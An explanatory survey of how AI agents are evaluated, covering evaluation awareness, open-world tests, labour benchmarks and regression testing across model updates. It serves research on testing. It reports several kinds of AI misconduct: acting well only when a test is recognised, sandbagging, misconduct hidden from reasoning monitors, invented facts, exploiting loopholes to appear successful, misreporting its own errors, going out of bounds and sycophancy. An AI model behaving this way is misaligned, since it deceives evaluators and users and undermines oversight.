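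Invented tool results can also contain errors. A file may contradict one the agent read earlier, or a website may respond implausibly. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to have another model search the written reasoning for signs of it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 showed them in 27.7% of runs at the high setting. Anthropic reports significantly more signs of awareness in Claude Sonnet 5's written reasoning than in that of its earlier models.

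These figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) instead tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, asking whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Within each developer's family, the newest model did best.

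The choice of transcripts can distort this measure. Every model in one comparison rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 more lifelike than those with other models. Which model appeared in the real transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although this has nothing to do with whether a conversation was a test. Li and colleagues partly correct for this. Their benchmark also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers this during a task or changes its behaviour as a result.

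A third method is to look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic used this method on training episodes in coding environments where cheating was a high risk. About 24% of the episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and almost none of that awareness appeared in the model's written reasoning. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work rather than the code itself.

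### Why conduct tests suffer more

A model that solves a hard problem without cheating has the skill to solve it, whether or not it knows it is being tested. Tests can still miss a skill if a model underperforms on purpose, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when told to. But faking good conduct is much easier than faking a skill, and a model that behaves well only during tests gets the same test results as one that always behaves well.

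Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 5% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 1%. Suppose it also mentions the test in only half of the runs where it recognises one. Excluding the runs that mention a test would leave 60% of the runs, and the agent would believe the situation was real in a third of those, so the measured rate would rise only to 1.7%.

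Awareness of being tested can also make a model's conduct look worse, since the model may act recklessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly judges them to be fake, AISI's 60 runs are weaker evidence of danger. But Astra might still mistake a real target for a fake one. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

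Some evaluators therefore decline to draw conclusions from affected tests. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of a suite about blackmail and other extreme acts. The suite had many variants of only three scenarios, and the model showed clear awareness of being tested in all three. Apollo likewise concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model's awareness was high and Apollo's testing period was short.

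### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can remove the most obvious signs of a test by using real software, consistent files and tasks with ordinary amounts of irrelevant detail. This is expensive, and each new model may detect signs that the previous one did not.

They can also rebuild scenarios from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol produce a new one. A simulator supplied the tool results. When another model had to pick the real conversation from Astra's version and the original, it chose Astra's 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo's purpose-built scenarios but well above the 0.76% in the original traffic.

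OpenAI's monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it stayed about the same when OpenAI excluded runs in which either model mentioned a test. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's does. Astra's lower count could therefore partly reflect misconduct that was harder to detect. The method also covers only the kinds of work that staff had already assigned. Because each model writes only one turn, the method cannot detect drift that would build up over many of the model's own decisions.

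Reading a model's internal activations can reveal awareness of being tested that the model does not write down. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which suppressing the internal signals associated with this awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. If an agent behaves worse once the signal is weaker, its earlier good conduct probably depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong signal or only part of the right one. Suppression can also disturb other processes in the model, so the altered model's behaviour may not show how the original behaves in use. Most outside evaluators have no access to activations, but they can still report, as Apollo did, how often the agent appeared to recognise the test alongside how often it misbehaved.

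## Evaluating open-ended goals

A test of conduct usually gives the agent a definite task, such as cancelling a booking, and records how the agent does it. Many of the jobs people want to give agents are less definite, such as an airline manager's request to "make delays less miserable for our passengers".

A goal is open-ended to the extent that many different results would satisfy it, success takes time and expertise to judge, and the agent must choose its own subgoals. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve how an airline treats passengers whose flights are cancelled. Many results could satisfy her, from clearer text messages to quicker hotel vouchers. She would not know for months whether the agent had succeeded, and even then she would need someone who understands airlines to separate the agent's effect from that of a mild winter. The agent would also have to decide whether to start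 with the complaints file, the voucher system or the gate staff.

To grade this job automatically, an evaluator has to replace the goal with something a program can measure, such as complaints per thousand delayed passengers. That number would fall if the agent improved the vouchers, but also if it moved the complaint form to a page nobody visits. A rubric could forbid that trick only if its author thought of it.

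Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that automatic tests favour tasks that developers can easily train on, and can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, even though it could have done the rest of the task.

Ambitious coding projects can do well on a measurable result and still fall short of the goal. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild the web framework Next.js for about $1,100 and announced that the new version covered 94% of the original. Later analyses found security weaknesses, which a coverage percentage does not measure. Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic spent roughly $20,000 having Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. It compiled the Linux kernel and passed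 a large fraction of the standard tests, but users complained that it could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, without extra setup.

People disagreed sharply about what the compiler proved. Kapoor and colleagues think this was because the project did not specify what it was measuring. The compiler was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use. The first of the six recommendations in the paper version of the essay, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), is to specify what is being measured.

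### Five criteria

In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world, and people judge the result by closely studying what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues define this kind of evaluation by five criteria. The table's last column applies these criteria to the researchers' first experiment, in which an agent had to publish an iPhone app.

| Criterion | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation | The app experiment |
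|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A sealed-off test environment | The real world | Apple's live App Store |
| Time a person would need | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks | Typically several days, including Apple's review |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One or a few | One |
| Human help | Only with setting up | Allowed when the agent gets stuck | Allowed, and counted |
| Basis of the verdict | An average score | Close reading of the agent's records | Whether the app appeared, plus the records |

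An evaluation does not have to meet all five criteria. Carlini's compiler project ran in a sealed-off environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was a single long task with some human help and a qualitative assessment. They also require public documentation of what the agent and the people involved each did, since without it the project would be ordinary use of an agent rather than an evaluation.

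The researchers allow human help in a test of autonomy because they want to find the most an agent can do. A person can deal with a CAPTCHA or a crashed program that would otherwise end the run for an irrelevant reason. This help is practical for one task but not for hundreds.

In Project Vend, one of the earliest cases, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks in 2025, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit each week, but Wall Street Journal journalists still persuaded it to give everything away. A test with scripted customers might have found the bad pricing, but it would probably not have included a large group of journalists trying to get free products.

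The AI Village, run by the group AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers and a shared group chat, and sets them goals such as raising money for charity or organising an in-person event. Agents in 2025 often made things up, misjudged their own progress and got stuck in loops, though those from late in the year did noticeably better. Some agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

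### Publishing an app

Apple reviews every app before release. A developer has to sign the software, write and publish a privacy policy, prepare screenshots, fill out forms and answer any objections from the reviewers. Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple app because they were more interested in this process than in the code.

The researchers gave the job to Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source scaffold. The agent had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They saw little point in hiding the test, since the model would probably recognise it.

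Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers then did two dry runs, without contacting Apple's submission system, to find faults in the scaffold.

In the full run, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. It then checked every five minutes for Apple's decision, which took ten days. The app passed review, and the researchers approved its release.

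The agent made two errors. It could not find the login details it had been given for the Apple developer account, and a team member had to suggest using them again. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers found the invented number only in a later check. They think the agent may have made it up because it had identified the task as a test.

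People intervened five times, and the researchers count only one of those interventions as unnecessary. That count depends on a judgement about which help was the agent's fault. The other four were due to Apple's requirements, such as a login prompt that blocks automated clicks, or to faults in the setup, such as a crash in OpenClaw. The count of two errors is also a little generous, because the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing and one of its advertising screenshots has obvious formatting mistakes.

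The run cost about $1,000, but writing and submitting the app accounted for only $25. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to economise, the agent began using shorter notes and handing the checks to subagents, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Someone trying to flood the App Store would check less often and pay far less than $1,000 per app. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published.

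Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would handle a rejection, an important part of the process.

### Research questions from unpublished papers

The app experiment is relatively easy to judge because an app is either in the store or not. Research is harder to judge because a paper can be complete and correctly formatted but still worthless. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Those researchers then graded the agents' results as if they were reviewing for the conference, a method Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

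This design prevents the agent from looking up the answer and uses graders who have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is a much noisier test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each of 20 machine-written papers had a 5% chance of acceptance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was accepted.

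One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models can take on, and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had $3,000 for model use, additional credit for GPU experiments, and six days, including a 24-hour extension. It could send drafts to a subagent and to outside AI tools for review.

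The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the other got 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent, after trying a few signals without success, had concluded that no usable signal existed.

The agents' engineering was good. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and both graders thought their initial ideas were similar to their own early ones. Kirgis and colleagues traced the failure to what happened next:

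- The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, often after small tests on artificial data.
- The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach.
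- Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviewer was still recommending rejection.
- They ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and length. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

A score alone would have left out most of this detail. An agent that cannot run experiments would get a 1, and so would one that runs them well but abandons good ideas too early, even though their developers would need to fix different things.

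The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to check whether the first model or scaffold was to blame. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing the paper. It did find a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

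Some features of the design may have disadvantaged the agents. They had days rather than the months the authors had, although each agent had to answer only one question from its paper. They also had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have influenced how they designed the test and interpreted the records.

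### Can a model judge open-ended work?

If models could grade research reliably, evaluators could run hundreds of shadow evaluations. In the two main runs, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, which matches the human verdicts, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Because both papers were bad, the result doesn't show whether the reviewer recognises quality or just rejects everything. Kirgis and colleagues would have needed to test it on some good papers too.

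Different models can also apply different standards. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own research questions, and two models reviewed the five resulting papers. Gemini 4 Argon's scores averaged 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder's averaged 4.1. Gemini gave one paper a 6 and recommended minor revision, while Muse gave it a 4 and recommended rejection or major revision. Both models rated the papers fairly high for correctness and low for clarity and general relevance, a pattern that may be more informative than either average.

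METR tested models' judgement directly in its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, in one task models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation is an open-ended goal. Many designs could be useful, the designer has to decide what is worth measuring, and a fault may appear only when someone runs the test. METR's staff are well placed to judge the designs because they would use the results. But their verdict of "none useful" doesn't show how close the best design came, and it reflects one organisation's needs.

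### Testing models on an employer's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested agents on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers gave agents three of his tasks, and they failed all three. By October, the group had turned the idea into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

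The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. The criteria a model meets may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it.

In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A grader that checked for working code, a complete dataset and a written conclusion might have passed all three, even though Astra's own mistake had caused the failures.

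In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again tested six models, including the two newest, named in the title. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

Models can be useful to Epoch despite these results. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the test difficult, but the score then covers only work they still cannot do, and could stay low while they take over more of the rest.

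The two scoring methods also measure progress differently. A model could improve from meeting 65% of the criteria to 90% without producing any work that Epoch would accept. Someone forecasting automation would want to see that improvement, but a manager deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know whether a person would still have to find and fix mistakes.

### The Remote Labor Index

Eleven tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and only Epoch can judge which work it would accept. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a compromise between a benchmark and an open-world evaluation. It gives agents 240 projects in 23 fields, all of which clients had paid freelancers to do. People compare the agent's work with a human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

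Human judges can consider aspects of quality that a program would miss, and the professional's version gives them a definite comparison. The sample of 240 projects is large enough to estimate a rate, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way at a score of around 40%.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six projects out of 240. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post, the main reasons for failure at that time were work below professional standard (45.6% of failures) and incomplete or malformed work (35.7%). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who had relied on the 2025 result for a year would have badly underestimated what agents could do.

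Fable 5.2 matched professionals on about two freelance projects in five but did not meet Epoch's standard for its own staff. The kind of work probably explains part of the difference. A freelancer usually gets a brief that describes what the client wants, so the client has already made many of the decisions that an open-ended goal would leave to the worker. Epoch's tasks left more of these decisions to the model, such as which experiment would be informative. The index is good evidence about commissioned projects but weaker evidence about work where the main difficulty is deciding what to do.

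### How much one or two runs can prove

The obvious objection to open-world evaluations is their small sample size. The app experiment had one full attempt, which succeeded. An agent that succeeds only one time in ten would produce that record 10% of the time, so the success rate could be almost anything. Two rejected papers also barely rule out a high success rate, because an agent that wrote acceptable papers 75% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time.

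Besides the two verdicts, Kirgis and colleagues have records of how the agents failed. Both agents gave up on ideas too soon and answered serious criticism with caveats. A different model in a different scaffold did much the same, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The evidence still covers only three runs on two questions, and the researchers accept that agents might do better on research that requires less creativity.

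When a person helps an agent, it is harder to tell how much of the success is the agent's. In one project that Kapoor and colleagues describe, coding agents had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and exploited loopholes to appear successful. One of them succeeded when a person guided it. That result is useful evidence of what a skilled person can do with an agent, but not of what the agent can do alone. Recording each intervention and the reason for it lets readers decide how much credit the agent deserves.

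Nobody can repeat the app experiment exactly either, because Apple may change its rules and a new agent could find the researchers' account of the first attempt online. Kapoor and colleagues published the agent's logs so that others could check their interpretation of the run, but the logs cannot show what would happen on a second run. People are also unlikely to read all of the logs, since those of a long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens.

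Graders who know that a machine wrote the work may be too harsh or too generous. Authors grading a shadow evaluation may also prefer their own approach to the question. These biases are unlikely to explain the two rejections, because both papers broke the length limit and the agents' own reviewer did not accept them. Bias would matter more for a borderline paper. Evaluators could then mix the agent's work with work by people and hide who wrote what, as METR did when project maintainers reviewed code. Hiding authorship is harder in a shadow evaluation, since the original authors would recognise their own question.

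Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used to rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. It can show that something is possible with a given model, scaffold, budget and amount of help. One success was enough reason for Apple to prepare for spam, because a spammer can try repeatedly and keep whatever gets through.

A company that wants an agent to release its apps needs to know how often the agent will fail, and how badly. Thirty more runs would give a rough answer, but at $1,000 each they would cost $30,000. Apple's reviewers would also receive 30 nearly identical breathing apps, the kind of spam the researchers had warned Apple about.

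## Regression testing across model updates

A test result describes one version of an agent, and companies rarely keep running exactly that version for long. A regression is a behaviour that worked in one version of a system and fails in the next. Regression testing looks for such losses by running tests again after something has changed. For the airline's agent, that could be any of the following:

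| What changes | Example | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The airline moves to a newer model | The provider releases it, and the airline usually decides when to adopt it |
| Serving systems | Some requests go to different servers or hardware | The provider, often without notice |
| Prompts | Someone rewrites a paragraph of the refund policy | The airline |
| Scaffold | A new release shortens long conversations differently | The airline or the scaffold's developer |
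| Tools and data | The booking service gains a function, or a help page changes | The airline or an outside supplier |
| Memory | The agent adds notes from past conversations | The agent, as it works |

Only some of these changes are to the airline's own code. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new model version, an edited prompt or an updated document collection can all change a product's behaviour while the application around the model stays the same.

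Unannounced changes are the hardest to catch. The airline knows to rerun its tests when it edits a prompt, and can run the old and new prompts side by side, but when the provider alters its servers, the airline has no reason to test then and no old version to compare with. If performance drops, it also can't tell whether the cause was the weights, a safety rule, the servers or chance. Pinning the model to a dated version, where the provider offers one, rules out only some of these causes. The airline's best defence is to repeat the same tests on a schedule, even when it knows of no change.

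### Losses behind a stable average

Suppose the airline runs 200 tasks once on each of two versions. The old version passes 160 and the new one passes 164, which looks like a small improvement. The results for individual tasks are less reassuring:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version passes | 148 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 16 | 24 |

Twelve tasks that used to work now fail. Some researchers call these negative flips. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for judging deployed systems, define a drift statistic that counts changes in both directions:

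$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the outcome that a version produces for request $x$. In the example, 28 of 200 outcomes changed, so $D$ is 14%.

To test whether the new version is better or worse overall, the airline can ignore the 172 tasks with unchanged outcomes. If the versions were equally good, each of the 28 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 12 would then occur 57% of the time, so the result is no evidence of a difference. This is McNemar's exact test. It would show a decline at the usual 5% level only if at least 20 of the 28 changes were losses.

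A test of the total can still miss a serious loss in one kind of task. Suppose ten of the 12 new failures are among 20 tasks about disputed refunds, and no refund task has improved. Ten losses and no gains would occur by chance in about one comparison in 500. The airline should therefore compare each important group of tasks separately. It also has to allow for the number of comparisons, because testing 50 groups at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 92% of updates if nothing had changed.

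Some of the 28 changes are probably noise. If the old version had a 50% chance of passing each of 40 tasks, about 20 outcomes would change between two runs of that version. Running the old version twice shows how many changes to expect without an update. The airline can then rerun the 12 lost tasks several times on both versions. It should leave the original runs out of this comparison because it picked these tasks for the old version's success and the new version's failure in those runs, both partly due to luck.

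Pass and fail are also crude outcomes. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund and one that cancels a stranger's ticket both fail, so a switch from the first mistake to the second leaves $D$ unchanged. Abbas and colleagues instead record the system's decision, such as answering, refusing, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. They acknowledge that this version misses changes in the content of an answer and recommend scoring correctness as well. Someone should inspect the requests that contribute to a high $D$, although a high $D$ is not a failure in itself.

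### How many runs a comparison needs

Small declines take many runs to detect. Suppose an agent's true success rate falls from 90% to 85%. The airline accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall. With independent runs, the number it needs for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With $p_1$ = 0.90 and $p_2$ = 0.85, $n$ is about 680 runs per version, or 1,360 in total. A tester who looks only for declines needs about 540 per version. The size of the drop matters even more. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes only about 200 runs per version, while detecting a drop to 87.5% takes about 2,500.

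Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number, because an easy task is easy for both and a hard one is hard for both. For paired tasks, the requirement is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,D}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If 14% of outcomes change between versions, the airline needs about 440 tasks, each run once per version. If only 8% change, 250 are enough. If the two versions' successes were unrelated, their outcomes would differ on 22% of tasks, and the airline would need almost 700. The tasks must all be different, because running a few tasks repeatedly does not make up for a narrow sample.

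Stopping early can save more runs. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses a running score to show which of two success rates better fits the results. Suppose the airline wants to know whether the agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. Each failure adds 0.69 to the score, because a failure is twice as likely at the lower rate, and each success subtracts 0.12. Testing stops with a fail when the score reaches 2.89 and with a pass when it reaches −2.25. These limits correspond to a 5% chance of failing an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a 10% chance of passing one that succeeds 80% of the time.

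Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in the first nine runs are enough for a fail. The test takes about 54 runs on average if either possibility is true, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. The airline has to choose this rule before it starts. If it applies an ordinary significance test after every run and stops at the first significant result, its false alarm rate will be far above 5%.

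### How AgentAssay reaches a verdict

*AgentAssay* implements these ideas in software that checks an agent after each change. It runs a scenario repeatedly and marks each run as a pass or a fail. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results, and compares it with a required rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

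Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive even though the agent scored 90%. Over 100 runs with the same score, the lower end is still about 83%. At 200 runs it rises just above 85%, and the agent passes.

When two versions are compared, the new one fails if its success rate shows a statistically significant drop of at least a margin the tester chose beforehand. It passes if there is no significant drop and the test was large enough to detect one. The size requirement stops a team from approving every update by testing it only a few times. One failed scenario blocks the release, and a person decides when the results are inconclusive.

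Release also depends on coverage. Besides tool coverage, AgentAssay defines four measures:

- Path coverage is the number of different action sequences seen, divided by an estimate of how many exist. The estimate comes from ecology, where researchers infer unseen species from the number seen only once or twice. If tests produce 40 sequences, 12 of them once and 6 twice, the estimated total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, so path coverage is 77%.
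- State coverage rises with the number of distinct situations the agent reaches, with diminishing returns.
- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme inputs that the tests have tried, such as an empty list or a refund of zero.
- Model coverage is the share of supported models that the team has tested.

The overall figure is the geometric mean of all five measures, so a zero on any one of them makes the overall figure zero. AgentAssay assumes that tests with higher coverage find more faults, but its experiments do not establish this. In the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, the same assumption held only weakly for ordinary code.

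Cost is the main obstacle to this kind of testing. At $5–15 per run, testing 50 scenarios 100 times each costs $25,000–75,000 for every update. Besides early stopping, AgentAssay proposes five ways to save:

- Fingerprints: it reduces each trajectory to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how it recovered from errors. It then tests whether the average fingerprint has shifted, which uses more of each run than a pass or fail does.
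- Adaptive budgets: at least ten trial runs show how variable the agent is, and a steady agent gets fewer runs after that.
- Stored trajectories: old records are enough for measuring coverage or checking whether past runs broke a rule.
- A cheaper model: if it behaves much like the expensive one, it can stand in for some runs. This can help after a change to a prompt or tool, but not when the update is to the expensive model itself.
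- Earlier results: the sequential test starts from what previous tests found. This makes errors more likely if the agent has changed a lot since then.

The experiments consisted of 7,605 runs of five models in online shopping, customer support and programming, and cost $227 in total. Early stopping cut the number of runs from 100 to 22, a 78% reduction. But every agent passed every run in this comparison, so the sequential test always stopped after the same number of runs. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

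AgentAssay also reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour. Pass-or-fail testing had zero, because the success rate never fell. This shows that fingerprints can detect differences in how agents work, but it doesn't show that they catch more failures. An agent's fingerprint would change if the agent started checking each booking twice, which harms no one, but might hardly change if the agent misread the refund policy.

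AgentAssay's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from a version of the method that analysed only stored trajectories. But according to the paper's own analysis, detecting a regression requires new runs of the new agent version. The tasks were also small, with outputs averaging about 100 to 560 tokens. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents, which would test the method much better, were still in preparation.

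### The same prompts on seven Claude models

How much behaviour changes from one model to the next depends on the kind of task. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt three to five times. The prompts covered login and password functions, checks on incoming data, and output in fixed formats that other programs read, such as JSON.

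Database and login functions stayed stable, but the JSON tasks changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. Any of these changes could break a program that expects an exact format, even if a person might not mind them.

Some changes were harder to classify as better or worse. When a prompt left out necessary data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. The newer behaviour may be safer, but it would break an application that relied on an answer.

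In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, although the model's name had not changed. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change to the provider's systems. With so few runs, randomness is at least as plausible, and the researchers saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They also worked by hand through Claude's website, which doesn't show exact version numbers.

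The study is therefore too small to estimate how often updates cause failures, and it tested single answers, not agents working over many steps. Its most useful proposal is to set a separate requirement for each kind of risk before an update arrives. In one example, a company adopts a new model only if more than 95% of its database code passes the tests, all of its JSON is valid, and a security audit finds no violations. Under these rules, better database code can't compensate for invalid JSON. The researchers admit that they chose their own thresholds by intuition.

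Chishti and colleagues cite an older study in which the share of GPT-4's generated programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that drop came from extra formatting marks around the code, which stopped the programs from running but did not make the code itself worse.

### When only the tools and skills grow

An agent can lose abilities even when its model stays the same. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) took 802 existing tasks and gradually gave the agent more to work with. Some tests added tools, some added skills (written procedures the agent can look up), and some added specialist agents to which a lead agent could delegate work. The researchers introduced the most widely used items first. Each task entered the test once everything it needed was available, and stayed in as the collection grew. Nothing was removed or altered, so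 every old task remained possible.

The retention measure is the relative change in performance on old tasks. The largest fall was 34.7%, when the pool of specialist agents grew, according to Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* project page. A fall of that size would take a success rate of 20% down to about 13%. Ke and colleagues also found substantial losses when the set of tools grew, but only mild ones when the agent gained skills. An overview chart in the paper shows drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for specialist agents, apparently from individual cases rather than averages.

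The 34.7% fall is also less dramatic than it looks. It comes from tasks drawn from Agents' Last Exam, where the lead agent passed only about 4–5% of 63 tasks, or about three. Losing one of those three passes would be a fall of a third.

On a set of office tasks, GPT-5 passed 26.0% when it received only the tools each task required and 30.2% when it received the whole catalogue. With the whole catalogue, however, it used nearly three times as many tokens, and some tasks that had worked before stopped working. A company that looked only at the average success rate would approve the larger catalogue and miss both problems.

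Memory had mixed effects too. The best memory system raised the success rate on the office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%, but lowered the score on the Agents' Last Exam tasks from 12.2% to 10.1%. A method that let the agent revise its own instructions helped it retain old tasks, but reduced its relative performance on newly introduced tasks by 28.5% in one setting. An agent that learns as it works therefore needs regular retesting on old and new tasks, even if its developers have changed nothing.

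### Two updates that went wrong

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI described the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The usual test scores looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

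OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. GPT-4o was a chatbot in this case, but an airline agent with the same flaw might grant a refund to anyone who insisted. A test suite with only polite customers who accept the rules would not reveal the flaw.

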